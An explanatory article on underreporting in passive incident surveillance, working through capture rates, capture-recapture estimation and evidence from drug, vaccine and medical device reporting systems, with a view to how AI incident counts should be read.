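# Underreporting in Passive Incident Surveillance and What It Implies for AI Incident Counts

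## What is an underreporting rate, and how can unreported events be counted?

Passive surveillance means collecting data on harmful events by waiting for people to report them. Regulators of medicines, vaccines, medical devices and workplaces all depend on it, partly because a single reporting channel can serve a whole country. Its main weakness is underreporting, which means that some events, and in certain fields most, are never reported to the regulator. Records of harm from artificial intelligence (AI) have the same weakness. Underreporting matters most where the count leads directly to action. Under a triggering rule, for example, a regulatory step such as a review or a binding requirement starts when the number of reported incidents passes a set threshold.

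Active surveillance means looking for events in records, samples or surveys without waiting for anyone to report them. Vermont once ran active and passive systems side by side. In the passive system, the health department received unsolicited reports of certain diseases. In the active system, a department employee telephoned a sample of medical practices every week to ask about cases. The CDC, the US public health agency, describes the comparison in its 2001 guidelines for evaluating surveillance systems.

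Passive reporting can be voluntary or mandatory, and many systems mix the two. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) accepts reports from anyone, but health professionals must report certain events, and manufacturers must report every adverse event that comes to their attention. VAERS is still officially described as a passive system because it relies on individuals to send in reports. Nobody, including manufacturers, is required to search for events.

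The capture rate, *p*, is the share of events of a defined kind that reach the reporting system, and the underreporting rate is 1 − *p*. The CDC guidelines call the capture rate sensitivity and define it as A/(A + C), where A is the number of real cases a system detected and C is the number it missed. Dividing a count by *p* estimates the true total, so 1/*p* is the multiplier. If the underreporting rate is 94%, *p* is 0.06 and the multiplier is 16.7, or about 17 events for every one reported. Small errors in *p* change the multiplier more when *p* is small. If the true capture rate is 4% instead of 6%, the multiplier rises from about 17 to 25, whereas a drop from 60% to 58% raises it only from 1.67 to 1.72.

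The numerator of a capture rate should include only distinct, genuine events, so it can be smaller than the number of reports. In May 2025 the public VAERS files began to include secondary reports, which come from an additional source about the same patient, vaccine and dose. These reports made the files larger without adding any events. Other reports describe something that did not happen or does not meet the definition. The CDC guidelines cover that error with a separate measure, the share of reported cases that are real.

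Even a clean count mixes several things. Written out, it is

reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × *p*

where exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as doses, hours worked or conversations. A million doses, one harmful event per 10,000 doses and a capture rate of 6% give 100 events and six reports. Twelve reports the next year could mean twice the doses, a product twice as harmful, or doctors twice as willing to write in. There is also a background rate, the frequency with which the same harm occurs without the product. Correcting for underreporting recovers the number of events that followed use of the product, and some of those would have happened anyway.

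### From an event to an entry in a database

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six successive filters that an incident must pass through to enter a public AI incident database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture by the database, and fit with the database's definition. The same sequence applies to any reporting system. In an invented medical example, a 78-year-old woman starts a new sleeping pill, falls on the way to the bathroom at night and breaks her hip.

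Somebody has to detect the harm, which is easy here because a broken hip brings her to hospital. Then somebody has to attribute it to the pill. Old people fall for many reasons, and a surgeon who does not ask about new medicines will attribute the fall to age. A doctor who does suspect the pill has to record the suspicion somewhere lasting, such as the hospital notes. Someone who has seen that record must then disclose it by taking the time to send a report to the regulator. The regulator must enter the report in its database without losing it in a backlog or merging it with another patient's. Finally, the event must fit the database's definition. A database restricted to deaths, or to drugs licensed in the past two years, may exclude it.

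The losses from each filter multiply. Suppose 1,000 such events occur, and detection, attribution, recording and disclosure each let through half of the events that reach them. Then 500 events are detected, 250 are attributed, 125 are recorded, and about 62 are disclosed. That is about 6% of the events, or one report for every 16. Removing all the losses from one filter would only double the number of reports. If a law required everyone who holds a record to disclose it, and everyone complied, 12.5% of events would be reported and seven in eight would still be missing.

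Most real filters pass some kinds of events more often than others. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these biases also compound across successive stages, so acute and dramatic harm is far more likely to be included than slow or diffuse harm. A rash an hour after an injection easily gets through most of the filters, while kidney damage after four years on a tablet can fail at every one. The 6% of events that pass every filter are therefore a poor sample of the 1,000.

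### Unreported, late, or outside the definition

An event can be absent from a count for three reasons that people often run together.

It may be unreported: it met the definition, and nobody ever sent it in. Only this lowers the capture rate.

A missing report may only be late. If a regulator has 40 reports for the previous year in January and 60 by the summer, an underreporting rate calculated in January would have been too high, because 20 reports had yet to arrive. The CDC guidelines treat timeliness and sensitivity as separate attributes. Delay can do harm even when the final count is complete. In one system the guidelines mention, health officials typically heard of a case of shigellosis, a contagious gut infection, 11 days after the first symptoms. By then the patient could have infected others, who could have infected more people.

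An event may also be missing from a count because it is out of scope. A reportable event meets the reporting rule's definition, and harm outside that definition is not underreported, however serious it is. Boden and Ozonoff, in *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Workplace Injury Rates*, give an example from Wisconsin, where an employer survey produced an injury rate 31% higher than the records of workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees. The compensation records included only injuries that outlasted a three-day waiting period, and the survey had no such threshold, so the difference in definitions, rather than underreporting to the insurer, might account for some or all of the gap.

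Late reports arrive with time, but out-of-scope harm is counted only if the reporting rule changes. The calculation of *p* must therefore exclude the last of the six filters, fit with the definition. A system with a narrow definition can capture nearly every reportable event and still miss most of the harm.

### Ways of estimating what is missing

A reporting system has no record of the events it missed, so every estimate of underreporting compares the system's count with a more complete one, called the reference standard. The methods differ mainly in where the reference standard comes from.

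In intensive record review, investigators compile a fuller count by hand. In an American study from the 1980s that Boden and Ozonoff summarise, investigators visited 192 workplaces and reconstructed each one's official injury log from medical records, clinic logs, accident reports and absence records. The original logs had missed about 25% of the reconstructed injuries that led to lost working days, partly because employers had logged some of them as injuries without lost days. The reconstruction had probably missed some injuries too. Record review is slow, which keeps samples small, and it can find only events that someone recorded.

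Linkage is cheaper where a second list already exists. Investigators match the two lists case by case and calculate the share of the second that appears on the first. Matching is difficult because names have variant spellings and ages are sometimes wrong. The usual technique gives each field of a record a weight, which is the base-2 logarithm of how many times likelier the field is to agree when two records describe the same event than when they do not. If sex agrees in 99% of true pairs and 50% of false ones, agreement adds about 1 to a pair's total. If date of birth agrees in 95% of true pairs and one in 20,000 false ones, agreement adds about 14. Pairs with a high total count as matches, pairs with a low total do not, and people judge those in between.

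Neither method can count events that left no record, so investigators have to survey the population to find them. In a Connecticut telephone survey, also cited by Boden and Ozonoff, only 21% of people whose doctor or other medical provider had identified an arm or hand disorder as work-related said they had filed for compensation. Surveys are also prone to error, because respondents forget, people who agree to take part differ from those who refuse, and a telephone interview cannot confirm a diagnosis. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) describes large British studies of stomach illness that avoided some of these problems by contacting participants every week and requesting a stool sample from anyone who fell ill.

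Surveys can also supply the pass rate of a single filter, and a chain of such rates yields a multiplier. *Estimating Community Incidence of Salmonella, Campylobacter, and Shiga Toxin–producing Escherichia coli Infections*, an Australian study, breaks the chain into four links: how many of the sick see a doctor, how many of those get a laboratory test, how often the test detects an infection that is there, and how many of the detected cases reach the surveillance system. Gibbons and colleagues work through a simple case. If 90% of infections cause symptoms, 60% of people with symptoms see a doctor, and 55% of those cases get reported, the capture rate is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.55, or about 30%, and each report stands for some 3.4 infections. (They reserve the word "underreporting" for losses after the patient has reached a doctor and call the earlier losses "under-ascertainment". One minus the capture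 rate covers both.)

The weakness of such chains is that errors multiply along with the rates. In the example of four filters that each pass half, the investigators might know each rate only to within ten percentage points. If all four are really 40%, the capture rate is 2.6% and the multiplier is 39. If all four are 60%, the capture rate is 13% and the multiplier is just under 8. Gibbons and colleagues complain that many published multipliers come with no measure of uncertainty. Desta, Ota and colleagues (2023) include one in *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario*. They estimate that in the first months of the pandemic there were 18 infections in the community for each reported case with symptoms, with a range from 12 to 29.

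### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture estimates the total number of events from the overlap between two or more incomplete lists. Biologists developed it to count wild animals. They catch some fish, tag them, put them back and fish again. The share of tagged fish in the second catch is roughly the share of the lake's fish that were caught the first time. With human events, a name or identity number serves as the tag.

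Suppose a regulator's database (list A) has 60 cases of some injury, a list from hospitals (list B) has 50, and 30 cases are on both.

| | On list B | Not on list B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On list A | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Not on list A | 20 | *m* (unknown) | 20 + *m* |
| Total | 50 | 30 + *m* | 80 + *m* |

Of the 50 hospital cases (list B), 30 are also in the regulator's database (list A), so list A contains 60% of the cases on list B. If it also contains 60% of the cases not on list B, then its 60 cases are 60% of the total, and the total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The two lists together contain 80 different cases, which leaves 20 on neither. Multiplying the cases on A only by the cases on B only, then dividing by the cases on both, gives the same number of missing cases, 30 × 20 / 30 = 20.

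*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a statistical paper with an application to deaths in the Gaza conflict, lists four assumptions behind the two-list estimate. The population is closed, so nothing enters or leaves it between the lists. Every individual has the same nonzero chance of capture. Presence on one list is independent of presence on the other. The matching between the lists contains no errors.

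Missed matches inflate the estimate. If misspelt names hide six of the 30 true matches, the overlap shrinks to 24 and the estimate rises from 100 to 60 × 50 / 24 = 125. Mismatched definitions also inflate it, because a hospital case outside the regulator's definition can never match. If ten of the hospital's 50 cases fall outside that definition, the correct estimate is 60 × 40 / 30 = 80, and the regulator has captured 75% of reportable cases rather than 60%. Investigators therefore need to restrict both lists to a common definition before they start.

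Unequal chances of capture push the estimate down. Suppose each list independently catches 80% of 100 severe injuries and 20% of 100 mild ones. Each list then holds 100 cases, and 64 + 4 = 68 of them are on both. The formula gives 100 × 100 / 68, or about 147, but the true total is 200. Applying the formula separately to severe and mild cases and adding the results gives 200. Careful studies therefore split or model the data by characteristics such as injury type and employer, though they can do this only for differences that somebody recorded.

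The method also requires every event to have a chance above zero of being listed, and violations of this requirement cannot be corrected in the same way. If another 100 injuries occurred that neither the victims nor anyone else recognised as injuries of this kind, no list would include them and the estimate would not change. Boden and Ozonoff argue that this makes capture-recapture particularly unsuited to chronic occupational disease, where both worker and employer may not know that work was the cause. The method can estimate losses at the recording and disclosure filters fairly well, but it cannot count events that are missing from every list because they were never detected or attributed.

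Independence is the assumption that analysts argue about most. Statisticians measure departures from it with an odds ratio. Among the cases on list B, 30 are on list A and 20 are not, so the odds of being on A are 30 to 20, or 1.5. Among the cases not on list B, the odds are 30 to *m*. The odds ratio *k* is the one divided by the other:

*k* = (30 / 20) / (30 / *m*) = *m* / 20, so *m* = 20*k*.

When *k* is 1, being on list B doesn't change the chance of being on list A, and *m* is the 20 found above. When *k* is 5, a case on list B has five times the odds of being on list A, and 100 cases are missing.

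| Odds ratio *k* | Cases on neither list | Total | Capture rate of list A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 90 | 67% |
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 60% |
| 3 | 60 | 140 | 43% |
| 5 | 100 | 180 | 33% |

The 80 observed cases are identical in every row, so they give no reason to prefer one row over another, and collecting more cases of the same sort would not help. *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) concludes that, because nobody can verify independence from the data, the two lists have to be designed to make it likely.

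Independence between lists is often unlikely with safety data. *Legionnaires' disease*, a study of notification in the Belgian region of Wallonia, compared official notifications with a list from microbiologists, but the same microbiologists were legally required to notify, so a case that reached them was more likely than average to be on both lists. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* suggests a similar problem with French hospital records, because the practitioners who code the diagnoses are often responsible for notifying the other sources. Severe cases also tend to appear on every list. These are all examples of positive dependence, with *k* above 1, which makes the standard estimate of the total too low and the estimated capture rate too high. Negative dependence, which can occur when two clinics serve separate districts and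 rarely see the same patient, makes the estimated total too high. Positive dependence is the better guess for most pairs of safety records, and if it holds in the example, list A captured at most 60% of the total.

A third list helps somewhat. It gives eight cells, seven of them visible, so analysts can estimate the dependence between any two lists, but they still have to assume something about how all three are related. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020) show in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* that, however many lists there are, the hidden cell could hold any number until the analyst adds an assumption. They propose stating how strong the dependence might be and publishing the resulting range. In the example above, someone who can defend a value of *k* between 1 and 5 should report a total between 100 and 180, widened for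 chance variation. Boden and Ozonoff did something similar with their two sources on American workplace injuries, recalculating their results at odds ratios of 3 and 5.

That seems the right way to read any two-list study. A single capture rate reported with no mention of dependence between the lists is calculated assuming *k* = 1, so it matters who filled in the two lists.

### What an estimate applies to

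The estimated capture rate can depend as much on the choice of reference standard as on the quality of reporting. In the worked example, the regulator's 60 cases are 75% of the cases on either list, 60% of the estimated total if the lists are independent, and 33% if the odds ratio between them is 5. Real estimates vary just as widely. For salmonella infection in the United Kingdom, Gibbons and colleagues found multipliers of 3.2 and 4.7 from studies that followed people in the community, and 40 from a model that reconstructed the reporting chain step by step. Taken at face value, these multipliers imply capture rates between 31% and 2.5%. Gibbons and colleagues suspect that the step-by-step method may count some losses twice.

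One group of studies in the review estimated each country's salmonella infections from the tourists who came home ill. The resulting multipliers ranged from 0.4 for Iceland to about 2,083 for Portugal. A multiplier below 1 would mean that Iceland reported more infections than occurred there, so returning tourists are probably a poor guide to infections among Icelanders.

A weak reference standard usually errs in a known direction. Record reviews miss events nobody wrote down, and positively dependent lists understate the total, so both tend to make a reporting system look more complete than it is. Loose definitions, double counting and survey respondents who blame the wrong cause can inflate the total, which makes the system look less complete than it is.

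Even with a good reference standard, an estimated underreporting rate applies only to one kind of event in one place and period. Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, adjusted American laboratory counts for undiagnosed illnesses. The multiplier was 1.7 for invasive listeriosis, which puts most patients in hospital, and 52.8 for campylobacter, which usually causes a few days of illness at home. The corresponding capture rates are about 59% and 2%, in the same country and the same few years. Boden and Ozonoff cite a similar contrast at three car plants, where medical records gave a rate four times that of the official injury logs for sudden injuries and about a hundred times that of the logs for disorders caused by repeated strain. An average across both kinds of injury would not describe either one accurately, and it would change with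 the mix of injuries.

Underreporting rates can also change over time. Toronto changed its criteria for COVID-19 testing within weeks, so Desta and colleagues modelled three separate windows between March and late May 2020 as well as the whole period. A change in estimation method can also look like a change in reporting. The American multiplier for campylobacter rose from 30.3 in the 2011 estimates, which Scallan Walter and colleagues attribute to a better adjustment for who seeks medical care and gives a sample, not to a decline in reporting. Where no estimate exists, analysts sometimes borrow a multiplier from a similar disease or a neighbouring country. Gibbons and colleagues accept this under certain conditions but do not favour it, because national systems differ in whom they cover, how well their tests work and whether reporting is mandatory.

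## How many harmful reactions to drugs and vaccines go unreported?

Kessler, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wrote in *Introducing MEDWatch* (1993) that a new drug typically goes on sale after trials on several hundred to several thousand patients. Trials of that size can easily miss a reaction that affects one user in 5,000. Regulators therefore depend on doctors, pharmacists and patients to report suspected reactions once the drug is in ordinary use. Drug-safety specialists call these spontaneous reports, and a widely quoted estimate is that 94% of reactions are never reported this way.

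### The 94% figure

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, a systematic review by Hazell and Shakir (2006), found a median underreporting rate of 94% across 37 studies from 12 countries. The interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the results, was 82% to 98%. The review covered studies that quantified underreporting by any method and in any setting. Each study started with a set of reactions that investigators had collected intensively, for example in a hospital or a general practice. The underreporting rate was the percentage of those reactions that nobody had reported to the local, regional or national system.

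| Reactions studied | Median underreporting rate | Capture rate | Reactions per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 37 studies | 94% | 6% | 17 |
| General practice, all reactions | 95% | 5% | 20 |
| General practice, serious or severe reactions | 80% | 20% | 5 |
| Hospitals, serious or severe reactions | 95% | 5% | 20 |
| A specific serious reaction to a specific drug | 85% | 15% | 7 |

Doctors in general practice seem more likely to report severe reactions, although only five of the ten studies there provided evidence of this. In five of the eight hospital studies, the median underreporting rate for serious reactions was still 95%. This may be partly because hospital patients are often very ill to begin with. Kessler observed that physicians may attribute an unexpected outcome to the disease and never consider the drug. Even in the 19 studies where investigators looked for one known reaction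 to one known drug, underreporting was 85%, meaning doctors reported only about one case in seven.

The median describes the typical published study, and an actual reporting system may differ widely from it. Each study counts equally, regardless of how many patients it followed, and some measured reporting to a local scheme while others measured reporting to a national one. Even in the middle half of the studies, underreporting ranged from 82% to 98%, which means from 5.6 to 50 reactions for every report, a ninefold difference. If someone has 30 reports about a particular drug and multiplies by 17, the resulting estimate of 510 reactions could be far too high or far too low.

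The 95% figure for all reactions in general practice also counts some reactions that regulators may not have wanted reported. In 1993 the FDA told doctors that it did not want a report of every reaction, just suspected reactions with a serious outcome, such as death, a hospital stay or disability. A mild stomach upset falls outside that request, so it should not count as unreported. This problem affects the rates for serious reactions less.

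The review does support the cruder conclusion that doctors fail to report most reactions. About three quarters of the studies found that at least 82% of reactions went unreported, in a dozen countries and with a wide variety of methods. Most of the studies would have to be wrong by a large margin, in the same direction, for doctors to be reporting the majority.

More recent publications give a similar overall figure. In *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) cite earlier work that puts the share of reactions reaching reporting systems at 6–10%. Reporting rates vary much more across studies of individual severe reactions. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets.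 Only 4% of 674 cases over six years had reached the national monitoring programme. The review also cites reporting rates of 71.6% in an Australian study of 81 patients with severe skin reactions and 47.5% in a group of 80 patients with anaphylaxis (a sudden, life-threatening allergic reaction).

The results of the two skin studies differ by a factor of 18, although both studies deal with reactions too severe for any doctor to overlook. The Canadian study covered a whole country, while the Australian study covered a single centre, where a few conscientious specialists could account for most of the reports. Even when a reaction is severe enough to be noticed, it may still go unreported.

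### Why health professionals do not report

García-Abeijon and colleagues reviewed 65 studies of why health professionals fail to report harmful reactions. The studies, most of them surveys, were carried out in 36 countries and published between 2007 and 2021. They group the reasons using a scheme that originated with the "seven deadly sins" of non-reporting, which the drug-safety researcher Inman named in 1976.

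| Reason | Typical content | Studies that found it | Average share of respondents giving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not knowing what, how or where to report; believing that only serious reactions count | 86% | 38% |
| Lethargy | Lack of time, forgetting, putting it off | 85% | 33% |
| Complacency | Believing that drugs on the market are safe and their serious reactions already known | 46% | 29% |
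| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
| Insecurity | Believing it nearly impossible to tell whether the drug was the cause | 34% | 34% |
| No form | Having no reporting form to hand | 34% | 37% |
| Legal fears | Worry about a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |
| Indifference | Believing that one case adds nothing to medical knowledge | 28% | 24% |
| No feedback | Hearing nothing back after earlier reports | 9% | 29% |

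One column of percentages shows how many studies found each reason, and the other shows the average share of respondents in those studies who gave it. Ignorance appeared in 86% of the studies, where an average of 38% of respondents gave it as a reason. The lack of a form appeared in only a third of the studies, but respondents in those studies cited it almost as often as ignorance. Age, sex and length of experience had little influence.

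Hailu and Mohammed (2020), in *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia*, reviewed 13 studies and found that about a third of health professionals did not know how to report a reaction. Health professionals in richer countries often complain of a lack of time too. At a workshop summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *Vaccine Safety Forum* (1997), a physician said that most American paediatricians had no time for long forms and proposed giving parents cards to send in themselves. Other participants blamed underreporting on fear of lawsuits, although very few physicians were by then being sued over vaccine injuries because of a federal compensation scheme.

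Diffidence and insecurity both come from doubt about causation. Doctors who don't report for this reason are applying a stricter test than the FDA, which asks for suspicions and does not expect a physician to establish the connection. Their doubt is reasonable, because the first attribution is often wrong. Kessler describes patients who had life-threatening allergic reactions during barium enemas, an X-ray procedure. Practitioners typically blamed the barium sulphate or another medicine and reported the reactions to the FDA's drug centre, but the cause was latex in the tip of the enema device. The reports were still useful, because the FDA could investigate them and find the mistake.

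Surveys of why professionals don't report reactions mostly miss losses at the attribution filter, because a doctor who never suspected the drug has no decision to explain. The results also depend on who answers, and professionals who ignore reporting forms may well ignore questionnaires about them. Response rates went as low as 16%, and none of the 65 studies described the non-respondents. Only three of the studies compared people who had reported a reaction with people who had not, which is a better test of what affects reporting than asking non-reporters for their reasons.

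### Vaccines, one event at a time

For vaccines, researchers have estimated capture rates for particular events, which avoids averaging over mild and severe reactions. In *The reporting sensitivities of two passive surveillance systems for vaccine adverse events*, Rosenthal and Chen (1995) divided the rate of reports of an event per vaccine dose by the event's rate in controlled studies. They did this for VAERS and for an older system that covered vaccines given in the public sector. Reporting was generally better in the public sector than in the private sector.

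They found that VAERS captured 68% of the cases of paralysis caused by the oral polio vaccine, but less than 1% of the rashes that followed the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The oral polio vaccine contains live virus and causes the paralysis it is meant to prevent about once in 2.4 million doses. VAERS was therefore at least 68 times as likely to receive a report of a case of this paralysis as of a rash after MMR vaccination during the same period.

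Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020) later used the same kind of ratio for anaphylaxis and Guillain-Barré syndrome (in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis) in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*. Their reference standard was the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the CDC and several large healthcare organisations that links vaccination records to medical records. For anaphylaxis after MMR, VAERS had 1.31 reports per million doses and the Datalink had 5.14 cases per million, a ratio of 25%.

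| Event and vaccine | VAERS reports per million doses | Datalink cases per million doses | Capture rate | Number of Datalink cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis, MMR | 1.31 | 5.14 | 25% | 3 |
| Anaphylaxis, chickenpox | 1.2 | 5.77 | 21% | 5 |
| Anaphylaxis, influenza (all types) | 0.2 | 1.53 | 13% | 17 |
| Anaphylaxis, 2009 pandemic influenza | 1.6 | 2.11 | 76% | 3 |
| Guillain-Barré, 2009 pandemic influenza | 1.33 | 6.08 | 22% | 9 |
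| Guillain-Barré, 2012–13 influenza | 0.59 | 4.94 | 12% | 14 |
| Guillain-Barré, human papillomavirus (HPV) | 0.23 | 0.36 | 64% | 1 |

Some of these percentages are based on very few cases, as the last column shows. (For anaphylaxis, the number of cases is the Datalink's rate multiplied by its doses.) The highest figure, 76%, is based on three cases of anaphylaxis, and its standard 95% interval runs from about 26% to complete capture. The 64% for the HPV vaccine is based on a single patient. If the Datalink had contained one more, the estimate would have been 32%. The 13% for influenza vaccines is more precise because it is based on 17 cases, and its 95% interval is roughly 8% to 22%.

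The estimated capture rates also depend on method. For anaphylaxis after one pneumococcal vaccine, Miller and colleagues obtained 13% from an analysis that checked reports against a case definition or a physician's diagnosis, and 27% from another, covering slightly different years, that accepted every report coded as anaphylaxis. The HPV capture rate is biased upward because it includes VAERS cases that began up to 200 days after vaccination, whereas the Datalink stopped at 42 days. Several of the VAERS reporting rates understate the true rate per injection because they are based on doses distributed, some of which were never injected.

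Some of the variation probably reflects how people report. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the CDC promoted VAERS heavily and enlisted the American Academy of Neurology to encourage reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome. One analysis of the pandemic vaccine found a capture rate of 55% among men in the US military and 15% among civilian men of the same ages. Miller and colleagues suggest that military reporting policy may explain the difference, although the military figure comes from only five reports. They also note that the neurologists and intensive-care doctors who treat Guillain-Barré syndrome seldom give vaccines and may not know that their patient recently had one.

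Publicity can change the capture rate within weeks. An early rotavirus vaccine caused some cases of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another. A capture-recapture study cited by Miller and colleagues estimated that VAERS received reports of 47% of the cases. According to *Surveillance for Safety After Immunization*, a CDC review of VAERS from 1991 to 2001 by Zhou, Pool and colleagues, VAERS had received 15 reports by 7 July 1999, shortly before the CDC announced the problem, and 121 by the end of the year. All the infants had been vaccinated by the middle of July, but most of the reports arrived because doctors and parents had heard the news.

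Reporting habits also seem to differ between states. Zhou and colleagues found 28 reports per million residents in Alabama and 113 in Alaska. An FDA study presented at the Institute of Medicine's workshop found that states with the most reports of serious events also had the most reports of milder ones. This could happen if doctors in some states were readier to report, but also if some states gave more vaccine per resident.

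Mild events are so common that hardly any of them could reach a passive system. *Adverse Events Following Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Vaccination and the Case of Seizures* reports 46 events per 100 doses, most of them fevers, among 2,149 children in the Italian region of Puglia whose families kept symptom diaries. VAERS received about 11 reports per 100,000 doses of its 27 most frequently reported vaccine types. The first rate is about 4,000 times the second, but the comparison is very rough, since the vaccines differ and small children also get fevers for other reasons. VAERS is also meant to collect clinically important events, and few parents or doctors would consider an ordinary fever important enough to report.

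### The claim that fewer than 1% of vaccine events are reported

Critics of vaccination often cite the figure that fewer than 1% of vaccine adverse events are reported to VAERS. If this held for serious events, the true number of deaths or disabilities would be more than 100 times the number reported.

The claim that "fewer than 1% of vaccine adverse events are reported" comes from Lazarus and Klompas (2010), *Electronic Support for Public Health–Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (ESP:VAERS)*, the final report on a research grant. The report gives no citation or data for it. The claim begins with "Likewise" and follows a sentence, also unsourced, stating that less than 0.3% of all adverse drug events and 1–13% of serious ones are reported to the FDA. People often attribute the claim to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the federal agency that funded the project,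 but the report carries a notice that its statements are not AHRQ's. A copy was filed with the North Dakota legislature as testimony in January 2021.

The project aimed to build software that would spot possible vaccine reactions in medical records and help doctors report them. For 30 days after each vaccination, the software checked a patient's new diagnoses, laboratory results and prescriptions. In a large Massachusetts group practice it flagged 35,570 possible reactions after 1.4 million doses, or 2.6% of vaccinations. That figure counts events that followed a vaccine, without subtracting the number expected to happen anyway. Lazarus and Klompas had planned to compare the results with VAERS, but the CDC, which was being reorganised, stopped responding to their requests. AHRQ's summary, *Electronic Support for Public Health* (2010), marks that part of the project "Not Achieved". The project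 therefore never measured what share of reactions is reported.

An older version of the claim is that only 1% of *serious* events are reported. Vaxopedia's *Underreporting of Side Effects to VAERS* (2017), a blog post that defends vaccination, traces this version to an old study of drug reactions. Kessler's 1993 article fits that account. It gives a figure of about 1% for serious events reported to the FDA, "according to one study". The study it cites is a 1987 survey of how Rhode Island physicians recognised and reported adverse drug reactions, which predates the opening of VAERS in November 1990.

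Data from Miller and colleagues allow a direct test of the 1% figure. VAERS had 0.2 reports of anaphylaxis per million doses of influenza vaccine. If those were 1% of the cases, the true rate would be 20 per million, and the Datalink, with 11.1 million doses, should have contained about 220 cases. It contained 17. For MMR, the same calculation gives about 77 expected cases, and the Datalink had three. If the 1% figure were right, the Datalink would have missed more than nine in ten cases of a dramatic, life-threatening reaction among its own patients.

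"Fewer than 1%" may still be true of all events together, because mild events far outnumber the rest, but even a correct overall rate can give badly wrong estimates for severe and mild events separately. Suppose 10,000 events follow a vaccine. A hundred are severe, and VAERS captures 68% of them. The other 9,900 are mild, and it captures 0.5%. VAERS then has 68 severe reports and about 50 mild ones, which is an overall capture rate of 1.2% and a multiplier of 85. Applying this multiplier to the severe reports gives almost 5,800 severe events, when there were really 100. Applying it to the mild reports gives about 4,200 mild events, when there were 9,900.

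Even if we reject the 1% figure, VAERS is far from complete for serious events. On the better-supported estimates, it misses about seven in eight cases of anaphylaxis after influenza vaccines and a similar share of Guillain-Barré cases after the 2012–13 vaccine. Multiplying the reported counts by about eight would be defensible for those two reactions.

Deaths caused by vaccines are harder to estimate from reports, because vaccines did not cause most of the deaths reported. The FDA and the Institute of Medicine reviewed 206 deaths reported to VAERS in 1990 and 1991 and concluded that a vaccine had probably caused one of them, according to Zhou and colleagues. Multiplying all 206 by 100 would give 20,600 deaths, but even if VAERS had captured only 1% of deaths after vaccination, nearly all of those people would have died of something else.

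## Does a legal duty to report close the gap in medical devices and hospitals?

One remedy for underreporting is to make reporting compulsory. The United States did so for manufacturers of medical devices in December 1984 and for hospitals and nursing homes in late 1991. American hospitals must also track harm to patients and report some kinds to the authorities. Government auditors have examined the results of these requirements several times.

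### Who must report device problems, and by when

Medical devices range from thermometers to implanted heart valves. Reports of harm from them go into an FDA database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), which also receives reports about AI-enabled devices. According to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, the duties depend on who is reporting:

| Reporter | Deaths | Serious injuries | Dangerous malfunctions | Deadline |
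|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer | 30 days |
| Hospital, nursing home or similar facility | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty | 10 working days |

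A malfunction counts as dangerous if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. Doctors in private offices don't have to report under these rules, but they and their patients can do so voluntarily.

Every deadline runs from the day the reporter becomes aware of the event. A manufacturer must evaluate the complaints it receives, but it has nothing to report if nobody complains. MAUDE is therefore a passive system despite the legal duties, and the FDA describes it as one in *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. The agency receives over two million reports a year but warns that they cannot be used to work out how often an event occurs, partly because of underreporting.

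Hospitals usually have to report only deaths to the FDA. They report serious injuries to the manufacturer, which must then pass the reports on, so a report can be lost at the hospital or at the company. More than 95% of MAUDE reports come from manufacturers, as Schneider (2025) notes in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*.

### The 99% estimate and what happened next

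The General Accounting Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office, estimated in *Medical Devices* (1986) that 99% of device problems in hospitals never reached the FDA. GAO surveyed a nationally representative sample of community hospitals about the most significant problems staff had with ten kinds of device in 1984. The hospitals described almost 1,200 problems. They had reported roughly half to someone outside the hospital, usually the manufacturer or a distributor, and 83% of those reports were oral. Slightly more than half of the health professionals surveyed did not know that the FDA had a reporting system.

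The 99% figure describes voluntary reporting, because manufacturers' duty to report began only in December 1984. It also covers minor problems as well as serious ones. Only 9% of the problems injured anyone and 37% could have led to serious injury or death, so many would not have been reportable under the later rules. But hospitals told anyone outside about fewer than half of the problems that injured a patient, and GAO later recalled that the more serious a problem was, the less likely the FDA was to hear of it.

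GAO expected the new duty to improve reporting only slightly, because manufacturers could report only the problems they knew about. Hospitals had told no one else about roughly half of the problems, so even if every manufacturer had obeyed the law, the FDA could have learned of only the other half.

In the first three years of the legal duty to report, the FDA received about 18,000 reports a year, up from about 2,500 voluntary reports a year before, according to GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989). If 1% of problems were reported before the duty, a sevenfold increase would raise that share to about 7%. This estimate is rough because the 1% applies to ten devices in hospitals, while the report counts cover all devices in all settings.

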